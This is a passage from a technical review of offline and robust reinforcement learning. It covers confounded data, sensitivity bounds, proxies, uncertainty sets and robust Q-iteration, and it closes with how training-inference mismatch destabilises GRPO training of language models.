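- For the action that the demonstrator took, the target is r + γV(s′), as in ordinary DQN.
- For every other action, the target is r_min + γ min V.

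The network doesn't need an estimate of p(a | s), because fitting by squared error averages the targets in the right proportions. In the one-step example, X gets an average target of 0.8 on 70% of records and 0 on the other 30%, so its fitted value is 0.56. To approximate min V, the algorithm samples states at random and takes the lowest estimated value among them. This can miss the worst state, which would make the bound too high.

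Li and colleagues tested the method on twelve Atari games. A trained demonstrator saw the full screen, while the learners saw a version with some regions masked. In Pong, the demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when its opponent is stuck in a corner. With the opponent hidden, shots to the centre look better than they are. Causal-DQN learned to aim for the corners instead.

They compared Causal-DQN with two learners that used ordinary updates on the demonstrator's data, one of which had a memory. A third DQN learner played the masked games itself. Some of the scores after one million steps were:

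| Game | Hidden from the learner | Demonstrator | DQN, own play | DQN, demonstrator's data | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent, score | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | Right half of ring, score, time | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Gopher | Tunnels, score | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| Chopper Command | Radar map, score, lives | 1,280 | 1,192 | 1,076 | 1,658 |
| Breakout | Score, lives | 219 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131 |
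| Ms. Pac-Man | Score, lives | 2,317 | 1,192 | 882 | 1,748 |

Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 times the demonstrator's score over the twelve games and beat the demonstrator in seven of them. The learner that played for itself averaged 0.13 times the demonstrator's score, and the two that used the demonstrator's data averaged 0.10 and 0.09.

These results show that Causal-DQN can learn good policies from masked screens, but several features of the test make it hard to credit the handling of confounding:

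- In half the games, the mask covers only the score and remaining lives. Li and colleagues chose regions that they considered unimportant for good play. A hidden score may influence the demonstrator, but it confounds the data only if it also affects what happens next.
- One million steps is a short run. The learner that played for itself usually began to improve after about three million steps, so its low average partly reflects slow learning.
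- The demonstrator kept playing throughout training, so the learners received a continuing supply of fresh data, not a fixed log. The detailed algorithm also replaces some of the demonstrator's actions with random ones. A hospital could not copy this without randomising some treatments.
- The masked regions persist from one frame to the next, so the proof does not cover these games.

The comparison also lacks a pessimistic offline method such as CQL. Fujimoto and colleagues found that ordinary value learning can fail on an expert's data even without hidden causes. Causal-DQN's low targets prevent overestimates of untaken actions whether or not the data is confounded. Running all the learners on unmasked screens would help separate the effect of confounding from that of overestimation, but the paper reports no such test.

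### When the update becomes imitation

Rearranging the causal Bellman equation shows how it ranks actions. Let c = r_min + γ min V, the target for an action that the demonstrator did not take. Then

Q(s, a) = c + p(a | s) × [ r̄(s, a) + γ × average V(s′) − c ].

If the demonstrator almost always takes the same action in a given state, every other action has a share near zero and a value near c. The demonstrator's action is worth at least c, so the learner copies it. The rewards barely affect this choice. Similarly, pessimistic learners can behave well with wrong rewards when they keep to states and actions that the data covers.

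Even with a less predictable demonstrator, the most common action often ranks first. For example, if the recorded values of all actions in a state lie between 50 and 55 points above c, an action that the demonstrator took more than 10% more often than any other always ranks first.

Simple imitation is therefore the most informative baseline for Causal-DQN, but neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes it. If the demonstrator sometimes samples worse actions, copying its most common action could even outperform it. Li and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the demonstrator relies on irrelevant parts of the screen.

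Li and colleagues' results with a second, stronger demonstrator are consistent with imitation. Causal-DQN averaged 55% of this demonstrator's score. It failed at Boxing, scoring −17, because the demonstrator fought in the masked right half of the ring. When they masked the left half instead, Causal-DQN reached the maximum of 100. On Asterix, it scored 586, compared with the demonstrator's 250,182. They suspect that this demonstrator used several good actions in the same state, which a policy with one action per state cannot reproduce.

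The advantage is much smaller against methods that already stay close to the data. *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the approach to continuous actions and tests it on 25 simulated robot-arm tasks. The expert acted on exact positions, while the learner saw only images. The causal version averaged 1.21 times the score of FQL, the method it builds on, and ReBRAC averaged 0.95 times FQL's score. Both FQL and the causal version include a term that imitates the data.

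This version also lacks the formal bound. It replaces the worst next state with the lowest estimate from an ensemble of value networks, all of which learn from the same confounded data through ordinary updates. In the hospital example, with enough data, every network would converge to the same estimates, 0.54 for the infusion and 0.75 for the tablet, even though the confounding would remain.

### A cap on the hidden variable's influence

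Researchers can narrow the bounds by assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden variable affected the collector. The usual choice is the marginal sensitivity model, which assumes that learning the hidden variable would change the odds of each action by a factor of at most Γ. If a doctor gives a treatment to half the patients with a certain record, the odds are 1 to 1. With Γ at 2, the odds for any one of those patients must lie between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1.

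This limits the unknown rewards. The average reward X would have earned when the collector did not choose it must equal a reweighted average of X's recorded rewards, with weights that each lie between 1/Γ and Γ and average 1.

If the rewards in the earlier example are all 0 or 1 and Γ is 1.5, X's unknown average is lowest when the 20% of failures get a weight of 1.5. This raises their share to 30%, so the average is 0.70. The highest possible average is about 0.87. X's true mean then lies between 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.77 and 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.87 = 0.82. The same calculation for Y gives 0.865 to 0.92, so Y is provably better. At Γ = 2 the two intervals meet at 0.83, and for larger Γ they overlap. A very large Γ gives the assumption-free bounds again.

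The conclusion is only as reliable as the choice of Γ. In the hospital example, the recorded odds of an infusion are 1 to 1, but 9 to 1 for severe cases, so the correct Γ is 9. An analyst who assumed 1.5 would get intervals of 0.45 to 0.62 for the infusion and 0.69 to 0.79 for the tablet. Both intervals miss the true means of 0.70 and 0.55, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the tablet is better. With Γ at 9, the intervals contain the true means but overlap widely.

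In 2018, Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou published a method that searches for the policy with the best worst-case result among all hidden variables that Γ allows. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that this search can be unstable because it divides by estimated action probabilities, and that its bounds are wider than necessary. They derive a direct formula for sharp bounds, the narrowest that are valid for a given Γ. Their estimator has the lowest possible variance among unbiased ones. It can also compare a new policy with a baseline such as standard care.

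Both methods apply to single decisions. The method of Hess and colleagues requires the user to know that the collector sometimes chose each action for every kind of recorded patient, and to supply Γ. They suggest basing Γ on expert knowledge or on rules of thumb derived from the data. For example, a user could leave out a recorded variable and measure how much its value changes the action probabilities.

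The intensive-care data of Pace and colleagues suggests that the true Γ can be large. They hid recorded variables and calculated the largest ratio between an action's probabilities for different values of the hidden variable. The ratio was 3.2 for surgical status, 8.3 for weight and 48 for age. These ratios compare probabilities instead of odds, so they are only a rough guide to Γ.

### Disagreement between possible worlds

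Pace and colleagues train several models of how the log could have arisen, instead of asking the user for Γ. Each model includes a hidden variable that stays fixed for an episode, a behaviour policy that depends on it, and a value function. The models differ in architecture and in prior assumptions about the hidden variable, but all must fit the log.

"Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding" splits the variance of a value estimate into three parts. One comes from randomness in the environment and another from limited data. The third, called delphic uncertainty, is the variance between worlds compatible with the data, and it remains even with unlimited data. The method subtracts a multiple λ of the delphic uncertainty from CQL's training targets.

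In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the hidden variable was whether a patient had diabetes. The method's advantage over CQL and imitation grew as the simulated doctor relied more on this information. They also used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays, hid up to 14 variables during training, and used them again to estimate how well each policy would perform:

| Hidden variables | Imitation | CQL | Delphic method |
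|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Weight | 64.2 | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| Age | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| All 14 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

This comparison includes the imitation baseline that the Atari study lacks. With all 14 variables hidden, the delphic method beat imitation by 2.6 points. Six clinicians who compared policies without knowing which was which also supported its advantage over CQL. But the estimates correct only for the variables the researchers hid themselves. Doctors may also have acted on facts that were never in the dataset, such as a patient's social circumstances.

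The method gives no worst-case guarantee. A few models cannot represent every compatible world, and if they all make similar assumptions, they may all give the same wrong answer. The user has to choose the model types, the priors and λ, and choosing them well requires some idea of what the collector might have seen, including whether that stayed the same throughout an episode.

### Recovering the answer from proxies

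Sometimes the log contains indirect evidence about the hidden variable. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that such proxies can give an exact answer under strong assumptions and bounds under weaker ones. An exact answer may also be possible if the action affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate step.

Suppose the hospital's records include two readings, each high for 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. One comes from an earlier visit. The other is a blood test taken before treatment, whose result arrives after the doctor has decided. Neither reading reliably reveals severity, but together they are enough to correct the infusion's average.

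1. Split the infusion patients by the earlier reading. Where it was high, 51% recovered and 78% had a high blood test. Where it was low, 62% recovered and 62% had a high blood test.
2. Find a score for a high blood test and a score for a low one whose average matches the recovery rate in both groups. The equations are 0.78h + 0.22l = 0.51 and 0.62h + 0.38l = 0.62. With unrounded figures, the scores are about 0.37 for h and 1.03 for l.
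3. Average these scores over all patients, including those who got the tablet. Half of them had a high blood test, so the answer is 0.70, the infusion's true recovery rate.

Statisticians call this set of scores a bridge function. If the earlier reading were unrelated to severity, both groups would give the same equation and the scores would have no unique solution. If the relation were weak, the equations would be nearly identical, and small sampling errors could greatly change the solution.

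In *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) extend bridge functions to long sequences of decisions with continuous actions, such as doses. They use the previous observation and action in place of the earlier reading. The bridge function Q must satisfy a version of the Bellman equation in which

Q(O, W, A) − R − γV(O′, W′)

averages zero for every combination of the previous observation and action with the current ones. Here O is the current observation, W the other proxy, A the action and R the reward. O′ and W′ are the values at the next step, and V is the average of Q over the new policy's actions. The hidden variable does not appear in the equation, and it may persist from one step to the next.

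The user must know a lot about data collection to apply this method. W must carry information about the hidden state, and the collector must not have acted on W itself. The previous observation and action must not affect W or the current reward except through the current state and action. They must also vary enough with the hidden state to give a unique solution. This condition is called completeness and is unrelated to Bellman completeness. The user cannot confirm these conditions from the log alone, because they involve a variable it does not contain. If the doctor had seen the blood test before choosing, the calculation could give a wrong answer without warning.

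*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses proxies to correct the reward term in a model of the environment, so that a planner can use data collected with more information than the planner has.

### Combining logs from different places

A single log may lack the proxies needed for an exact answer, and the policy may be meant for a different population. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines several source datasets to estimate what would happen in a target environment. In medicine, for example, one source might identify how treatments affect recovery, and another how patients' conditions change over time.

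The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others. Switches on the graph mark the mechanisms that differ between each source and the target. The rules of causal inference then show which quantities can carry over unchanged. For the confounded parts, Liao and colleagues use proxies, negative controls or instruments. A negative control is a variable that the action cannot affect, or one that cannot affect the outcome, so any apparent effect reveals confounding. An instrument changes the action but affects the outcome only through the action. For example, if patients see whichever doctor is on duty and the doctors differ only in how often they prescribe infusions, the duty roster is an instrument.

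Once the data and assumptions determine the target quantities, the method uses confidence sets and pessimism to handle the remaining uncertainty, which comes from limited samples and coverage. For single decisions and simple linear function classes, the shortfall decreases as 1/√N, where N is the number of records. The version for sequences of decisions assumes linear functions and Gaussian noise in the transitions.

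These guarantees require more knowledge of how the data were collected than any others covered here. The user must know which mechanisms differ between the datasets and have valid instruments, controls or proxies in the right datasets. Completeness conditions must also hold. If the causal graph wrongly marks a mechanism as shared, the confidence sets can shrink around the wrong value as the datasets grow.

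## Training data from an environment that differs from deployment

Liao and colleagues' method transfers a policy to a new population, but the user must know which mechanisms differ there. Often the user knows only that conditions will differ, for example because a warehouse robot's grippers wear down or a simulator's friction is slightly wrong. Robust reinforcement learning handles this by optimizing the policy for the worst case over an uncertainty set of nearby environments.

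### The robust objective

The goal is the policy with the highest return in its own worst environment:

max_π min_{P ∈ U} J_P(π).

Here P gives the probabilities of the next states, U is the uncertainty set, and J_P(π) is the expected return of policy π when next states follow P. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, describes this as a game in which the user picks a policy and an adversary, sometimes called Nature, then picks the transition probabilities. U covers changes in how the environment responds, but not false sensor readings at run time.

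Most methods let the adversary choose separately for each state-action pair, a condition that theorists call rectangularity. It leads to a robust version of the Bellman update:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × min_{P ∈ U(s, a)} E_P[V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the highest Q-value in the next state. Repeated exact updates converge, as in the ordinary case. However, rectangularity adds pessimism. If the floor may be more slippery than in training, a rectangular set also includes floors that are slippery only for the actions the policy happens to choose.

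The user also has to choose how to measure the distance between environments. Total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution of next states into another. Chi-squared and KL divergences depend on the ratios between the probabilities in the two distributions. Suppose two next states are equally likely in training, and the user wants to allow for a change to 40% and 60%. The table gives the radius this requires and what the same radius allows for a rare event such as a crash.

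| Distance | Radius needed | Crash has 0.1% probability in training | Crash never happens in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | up to 10.1% | up to 10% |
| Chi-squared | 0.04 | up to 0.7% | 0% |
| KL | 0.02 | up to 1.2% | 0% |

Only total variation allows for events that never happened in training. This suits a case where worn grippers drop boxes that new ones always held, but the learner may have no data on what happens next. Wasserstein distance, another option, also depends on how far apart the states are, so a box that lands a centimetre off is a smaller change than a box that lands on the floor.

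### What a fraction ρ costs

In the simplest uncertainty set, the adversary may replace a fraction ρ of each transition with any outcome. The worst choice is always the state with the lowest value, so the worst-case next value is

(1 − ρ) × average of V(s′) + ρ × min V.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to states worth 100 and 50, the worst state is worth 0, and ρ is 0.1. The worst-case value is 0.9 × 75 = 67.5. A total variation set with the same radius gives 65, because the adversary can choose which outcomes become less likely, and moves the full 0.1 of probability from the state worth 100 to the worst state.

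The loss compounds over an episode. If every step pays 1 and the worst state is a crash that pays nothing from then on, the worst-case return over H steps is

1 + (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)² + … = (1 − (1 − ρ)^H)/ρ.

With ρ at 0.01, this is about 63 for an episode of 100 steps and about 100 for an episode of 1,000. With ρ at 0.1, it is about 10 in both cases. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that, for total variation sets, the same formula gives an upper bound on the gap between the robust values of the best and worst states.

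When the worst state is worth zero, replacing a fraction ρ has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to (1 − ρ)γ. With ρ at 0.1, a reward 50 steps away keeps 0.5% of its value, even before ordinary discounting. The planner becomes more short-sighted but does not look for actions that withstand the change, because the change affects every action equally. Under total variation, it also avoids actions with unpredictable outcomes, because the adversary removes their best outcomes.

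### Robust fitted Q-iteration

A learner with a fixed dataset has records from only one environment in the set. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, get around this by rewriting the worst case as an average over the recorded environment. For a total variation set whose worst state is worth zero, the worst-case next value equals

max_η { (1 − ρ)η − average of max(η − V(s′), 0) }.

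The number η acts as a threshold on next-state values. In the example with next states worth 100 and 50, the best η is 100, and the formula gives 90 − 25 = 65, as before.

Solving for η separately at every state-action pair would take too long, so Panaganti and colleagues train a second network g(s, a) to output it. Their algorithm, robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), repeats two steps:

1. Train g to maximise the average of (1 − ρ)g − max(g − V(s′), 0) over the data, where V comes from the current value network.
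2. Fit a new value network to the targets r + γ[(1 − ρ)g − max(g − V(s′), 0)].

When g is 100, a record that leads to the state worth 100 contributes 90 inside the brackets, and a record that leads to the state worth 50 contributes 40. Their average is again 65.

The guarantee requires four conditions. The data must cover every policy, but only under the training dynamics. The value class must be approximately complete under the robust update, and the class for g must contain nearly optimal thresholds. The environment must also have a fail state that gives zero reward and cannot be left, such as when a robot has fallen and cannot get up. Without a fail state, the formula includes the lowest value of any state, which is hard to find when a network represents the values.

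The main term in the bound on the shortfall is

16/(ρ(1 − γ)³) × √(18C log(2|F||G|/δ)/N),

where N is the number of records, √C the largest coverage ratio, |F| and |G| the numbers of candidate value and threshold functions, and δ sets the probability of failure. With γ at 0.99, ρ at 0.5, C at 1 and the logarithm at 20, reducing this term to 10 points out of 100 takes about 4 × 10^15 records. The bound also grows without limit as ρ approaches zero, where the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. This reflects the method of proof, since the ordinary problem is not infinitely hard.

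### Tests in altered simulators

Panaganti and colleagues compared RFQI with fitted Q-iteration (FQI), its non-robust counterpart. They trained both on the same data and then changed the simulator:

| Simulator | Change at test time | FQI | RFQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed data | Foot joint stiffness from 0 to 15 | about 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, D4RL data | Joint damping changed by 30% | about 1,400 | 3,000 |
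| Half-cheetah, D4RL data | Joint stiffness changed by over 50% | 4,300 | about 5,500 |

On CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, RFQI's return was 75% higher than FQI's when random actions replaced 40% of the chosen ones. On the D4RL data, RFQI gained nothing when the range of the hopper's motors, its thigh stiffness, or the half-cheetah's damping or friction changed. The suspected cause is that the data was not representative with respect to those parameters.

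The best ρ was 0.5 for CartPole and the hopper, and 0.3 for the half-cheetah. Taken literally, a ρ of 0.5 means that half of all transitions may end in a fall. These simulators are deterministic, so the exact robust update for ρ = 0.5 is an ordinary update with a discount factor of 0.495 instead of 0.99, which gives a planning horizon of about two steps. The trained version may behave differently because g is only approximate. Panaganti and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for both methods, so their comparison does not show whether a shorter planning horizon alone would have produced the gains.

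### Double pessimism

RFQI's theory requires data that cover every policy because the algorithm has no penalty for thin data. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) guards against both thin data and changed dynamics. Its algorithm first collects all models of the environment that are close to the best-fitting model on the recorded states and actions. It then rates each policy by its lowest return over those models and every environment within the chosen radius of each model, and selects the policy with the highest rating.

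For total variation sets, the shortfall in worst-case return is at most on the order of H²√(CL/n), where n is the number of recorded episodes and L is the logarithm of the effective number of candidate models. For KL sets, the bound has an extra factor of exp(H/λ)/ρ, where λ is an assumed lower limit on a variable like η. If H is ten times λ, the exponential alone is about 22,000. The only neural networks the theory covers are two-layer ones whose weights stay near their starting values.

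The coverage measure C involves only the best robust policy, but in every environment of the set. C is the average over the data of (d/μ)², where d is that policy's visit frequency in the least favourable of those environments. Suppose an action leads to a jammed conveyor 1% of the time in training, and the set allows up to 11%. For that transition alone, C is about 2. If the conveyor jams only 0.01% of the time in training and the set allows up to 10.01%, C is about 101, and the same bound requires 50 times as many episodes. If it never jams in training, C is infinite, and no way of choosing actions in training can produce the missing records.

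### States that training never reaches

A learner that runs its own episodes might seem better placed, because it can go wherever its estimates are uncertain. Lu and colleagues prove that this is not enough. Their example has two states and lasts three steps:

- The good state pays 1 per step, and in training it always leads back to itself. Every episode starts there.
- The bad state pays nothing. One of its two actions returns to the good state with probability p, and the other with a lower probability q. The learner does not know which is which.

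Under the total variation set, the adversary can move the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability ρ. The learner has never seen the bad state, so it has to guess which action is better there. With ρ at 0.1, p at 0.9 and q at 0.5, the best worst-case return is 2.79, and picking the wrong action lowers it by 0.04. Guessing therefore loses 0.02 per episode on average, and more training episodes would not reduce this loss. Lu and colleagues extend the example to longer episodes and show that any algorithm's total loss over K episodes of H steps is at least of the order of ρHK.

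Making the bad state reachable in training does not help if the learner reaches it too rarely. If the good state leads to it with probability 2^−H, where H is the episode length, a learner with 50-step episodes would see it about once in 10^15 steps. Lu and colleagues also found an error in an earlier proof that learning is efficient when training transitions can reach every state.

The example is easy for a learner that can query a simulator about any state and action, because it can query the bad state directly. Starting some training episodes in unusual states, such as with the robot already on its side, gives part of the same benefit.

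Otherwise, a condition on the environment removes the obstacle. Lu and colleagues call it vanishing minimal value, and it requires the worst state to have an optimal robust value of zero. A fail state is sufficient but not necessary. The adversary's worst move is then to a state where no action helps, so the learner has nothing to learn there. The worst case over the total variation set equals (1 − ρ) times the worst case over a second set, which contains only distributions that raise each training probability by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ), so next states that never occur in training still have probability zero.

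Under this condition, with S states and A actions, their algorithm needs about min(H, 1/ρ) × H²SA/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms, to find a robust policy within ε of the best. With 100-step episodes and ρ at 0.1, this is a tenth as many as for an ordinary problem, because the distant future counts for less. They apply the algorithm to stock control with shifting demand, where an emergency state for excessive backlogs satisfies the condition.

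### Extending the result to neural networks

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) extends interactive learning to general function classes. After each episode, the algorithm keeps every value function that roughly satisfies the robust Bellman equation on the data so far, then follows the most optimistic one. The average shortfall over K episodes shrinks as 1/√K, and the bound does not depend on the number of states.

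The bound contains d, the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, instead of coverage. Roughly, d is the length of the longest sequence of policies in which each can expose an error that the earlier ones could not. The function class must be complete under the robust update, and any next state possible in a shifted environment must also be possible in training. KL and chi-squared sets meet this second requirement automatically, but total variation sets still need fail states.

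For total variation, the theorem requires on the order of H⁵ × min(H, 1/ρ)² × dL/ε² steps, where L is now the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. With H at 100, ρ at 0.1, d at 10, L at 20 and ε at 10, that is 2 × 10^12 steps. The corresponding KL bound is proportional to the square of the radius. This cannot be right when the radius is small, because the bound would require almost no data as the problem approaches ordinary reinforcement learning.

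Ghosh and colleagues trained a neural version on CartPole for 500 episodes, using a total variation set, and then tested it in altered versions of the simulator. The maximum return is 500, and each result averages 20 episodes for each of three training runs. When 20–50% of actions were random, the robust learner's return was about 15–30% higher than that of the best non-robust method based on value functions. When the pole was between a quarter and twice its usual length, the robust learner's return stayed near 500, while that of the best non-robust method ranged from about 330 to 480.

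These gains may not come from the robust update. In the pseudocode for the neural version, the training target is the ordinary one plus a correction, and the second network is trained to bring that correction close to zero. If the correction reached zero, only the ordinary update would remain. Ghosh and colleagues also varied the radius by disturbance, using 0.6 for random actions and 0.5 for changes in force or pole length.

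### Who chooses the uncertainty set?

A learner can use the counts in its data to calculate how uncertain it is about the training environment, but not how much the environment will change later. For example, a million records from spring give a precise estimate of how often new grippers drop a box, but not of how fast grippers wear.

Experiments confirm that the best radius depends on the change in the environment. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained policies on a hopper log and tested them under different amounts of added noise. At a noise level of 0.05, a small radius was sufficient. At 0.2, performance fell with a radius of 1 and recovered with a radius of 20 or 50. Because the training log was the same in every test, no one could have chosen the right radius from the log alone.

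The worst-case value also depends on the shape of the set. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds boxes, convex hulls and ellipsoids from the same samples of action values. Suppose one sample gives actions A and B the values 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 10. The box contains every combination in these ranges, including 0 for both, so a coin toss between A and B has a worst-case value of 0. The convex hull contains only mixtures of the two samples, and the coin toss is worth 5 in all of them.

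Choosing a radius from evidence requires data on how the environment changes. In forecasting problems outside reinforcement learning, *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the radius near a high quantile of past forecast errors, which requires a record of what happened after each forecast. Warehouse operators with several years of logs could do something similar. If grippers dropped 2% of boxes last spring and 6% last autumn, the total variation distance between the two seasons was 0.04 for that transition. That estimate applies only if this year's wear on the grippers resembles last year's.

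Choosing a very large radius to be safe has its own cost, because a short-sighted robot may never start a long task.

### Policies that adapt after deployment

In the position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ni, Jain and colleagues argue that if a policy will keep interacting with its environment, offline training should instead prepare it to improve there. They call the result an adaptive policy prior. It needs memory so that earlier observations can affect later actions, exploration so that uncertain but promising actions stay possible, and self-correction so that it abandons what fails.

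Adapting to the environment can improve a policy's worst-case reward. Suppose a policy acts for 100 steps in one of two environments. In the first, action X gives a reward of 1 per step and action Y gives nothing. In the second, these rewards are reversed. Action Z gives 0.6 per step in both. Among policies without memory, the one with the best worst case always chooses Z, for a total reward of 60. A policy with memory can try X once and switch to Y if X gives nothing, for a total of at least 99.

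Rectangular sets remove most of the advantage of adapting. Because the adversary chooses for each action separately, these sets also include an environment where neither X nor Y is rewarded. A policy that tries both and then settles on Z earns 58.8 there, slightly less than always choosing Z. If the adversary can also change the environment at every step, as in the sets of Lu and colleagues, the policy learns nothing about the next step from a trial. Adaptation therefore works best when the environment differs from training but then stays the same.

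It also depends on the robot surviving its mistakes. If the wrong choice between X and Y destroyed the robot, the first trial could end the episode, and Z would be the better choice. Ni and colleagues accept that some conservatism may still be necessary, and that values for unseen actions tend to become too high again once training relaxes it. They object to excessive conservatism because training that gives unseen actions almost no probability can make good ones hard to recover later, even when the policy gets the chance to learn.

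Ni and colleagues suggest a Bayesian version of offline learning. The learner assigns a probability to each environment that could have produced the data, and trains a policy to do well on average over them. After deployment, each new observation shifts the probabilities towards environments that explain it. The policy tries an action with an uncertain effect when the expected benefit of learning that effect exceeds the expected loss from trying it. They cite studies in which such policies outperform fixed ones on simple problems similar to the example with X, Y and Z. They write that it is an open question how guarantees should change when conditions shift after training.

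The problem of choosing an uncertainty set remains in the Bayesian version. After a million records from new grippers, almost all the probability falls on environments where grippers behave like new ones. The policy would be slow to recognise worn grippers, or might never do so, unless the user had included wear among the possibilities before training.

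## Language models trained on mismatched samples and faulty rewards

A language model in reinforcement learning usually writes its own training data. Chi-Squared Preference Optimization learns from a fixed set of human preferences, but developers train most reasoning models with a loop that collects new answers at every step:

1. An inference engine, a program built for fast text generation, samples several answers to each prompt from the current model.
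2. A verifier gives each answer a score of 1 or 0. It may compare the final number with an answer key, run the answer's code against tests, or ask another language model.
3. A separate training engine calculates the probability of every token in these answers and adjusts the model's weights. Answers that scored above the average for their prompt become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

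In GRPO, the most common version, an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers scores 1 and the others score 0, its advantage is 1.73 and theirs is −0.58. If all four score the same, their advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The current model writes the answers, so its coverage ratio should be 1, and the learner should need no penalty for unfamiliar actions. This holds only if the sampler is the model in training, which may not be true. The training loop also relies on the scores, which can be wrong.

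### Why two engines disagree about the same token

*QaRL* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating answers takes about 70% of the training time, so developers use a separate engine optimised for speed. This engine loads the same weights as the training engine but adds numbers in a different order. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, while adding the two small numbers first gives 101.

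*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces the differences to two sources. The engines use different code for the same operation, and even identical code may split a sum differently depending on how many answers it processes at once.

Most of the resulting differences are tiny. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers", and the engines gave most of the words almost the same probability. But after "states", the inference engine gave "that" the highest probability, while the training engine gave a probability of 0.56 to a colon and a new line. In typical training batches, the engines' probabilities for a few tokens differed by a factor of up to about 2.7.

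Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, have larger mismatches because a rounding difference can change which subnetworks process the token. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one such model, rounding explained the many small differences, while differences in routing made the rare large ones much worse.

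The differences can also accumulate more in longer answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Beyond Precision* that the error in the training gradient is at most a constant times T², where T is the length of the answer. In their runs, the average length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, which raises this limit at least ninefold, though the actual error may grow more slowly.

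### Reweighting the samples

Importance sampling can correct for the mismatch because the inference engine records the probability of every token it samples, which few hospital or factory logs do. If the training engine gives a token probability p and the inference engine gave it q, the importance ratio is

k = p/q.

The correction multiplies the token's contribution to the gradient by k, so a few very large values of k can dominate the update. Yu and colleagues measured a mixture-of-experts model in which tokens with k above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in k. They derived a limit on the error with exact correction that was more than twenty times the limit without correction.

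Developers therefore modify the ratio:

- Truncation replaces k with min(k, C), where C is a fixed cap such as 2.
- Masking ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a chosen interval.
- Sequence-level methods multiply the ratios of all tokens in an answer, then truncate the product or discard the answer.

Correcting each token separately doesn't correct for how often the text before it was sampled. Suppose the inference engine begins 60% of its answers with a certain word, the training engine would do so 50% of the time, and both assign the same probabilities to every later token. The first word gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, but every later token gets a weight of 1, so answers that begin with this word still supply 60% of the training signal for later tokens, instead of 50%. Weighting the whole answer by the product of its token ratios, here 0.83, would fix this, but over thousands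 of tokens such a product is as unstable as it is for long logged episodes.

A fixed cap also treats high-probability and low-probability tokens differently. Suppose the training engine's odds for a token are four times the inference engine's, and let p be the training engine's probability for that token. The ratio of the two engines' probabilities is 1.3 if p is 0.9 and 3.7 if p is 0.1. A cap of 2 affects only the second token, although the odds differ by the same factor for both. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p) with λ = 2.3, which lowers both ratios slightly, to 1.23 and 3.07.

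### Collapse with correct rewards

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* tests how much damage the mismatch does by itself. It introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit, and compares it with the widely used engine vLLM. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on mathematics problems in two runs that differed only in the inference engine. With vLLM, training went well for 280 steps, but then the training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26 and the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.29 to 0.07. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.75 and the AIME score to 0.53.

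GRPO makes several updates with each batch of answers. To keep these updates small, it compares each token's new probability with its old one, which either the training engine or the inference engine can supply. Both choices failed with the smaller model Qwen3-1.7B. When the training engine recalculated the old probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after about 1,665 steps. When the inference engine supplied them, the reward fell to about 0.4. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93.

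Using recalculated probabilities means measuring each update from a distribution that did not produce the answers. Using the inference engine's probabilities avoids this error, but the training engine still computes the gradient from its own version of the model, so an update that works there may not work in the engine that generates the next answers. In a short test using the inference engine's probabilities, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the one indicated by their advantages, compared with none with VeXact.

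Developers often track the KL divergence between the old and new models as a warning signal, but it did not reveal the first failure. In the run with recalculated probabilities, the divergence stayed close to its value in the VeXact run for 700 steps, while the reward was already falling.

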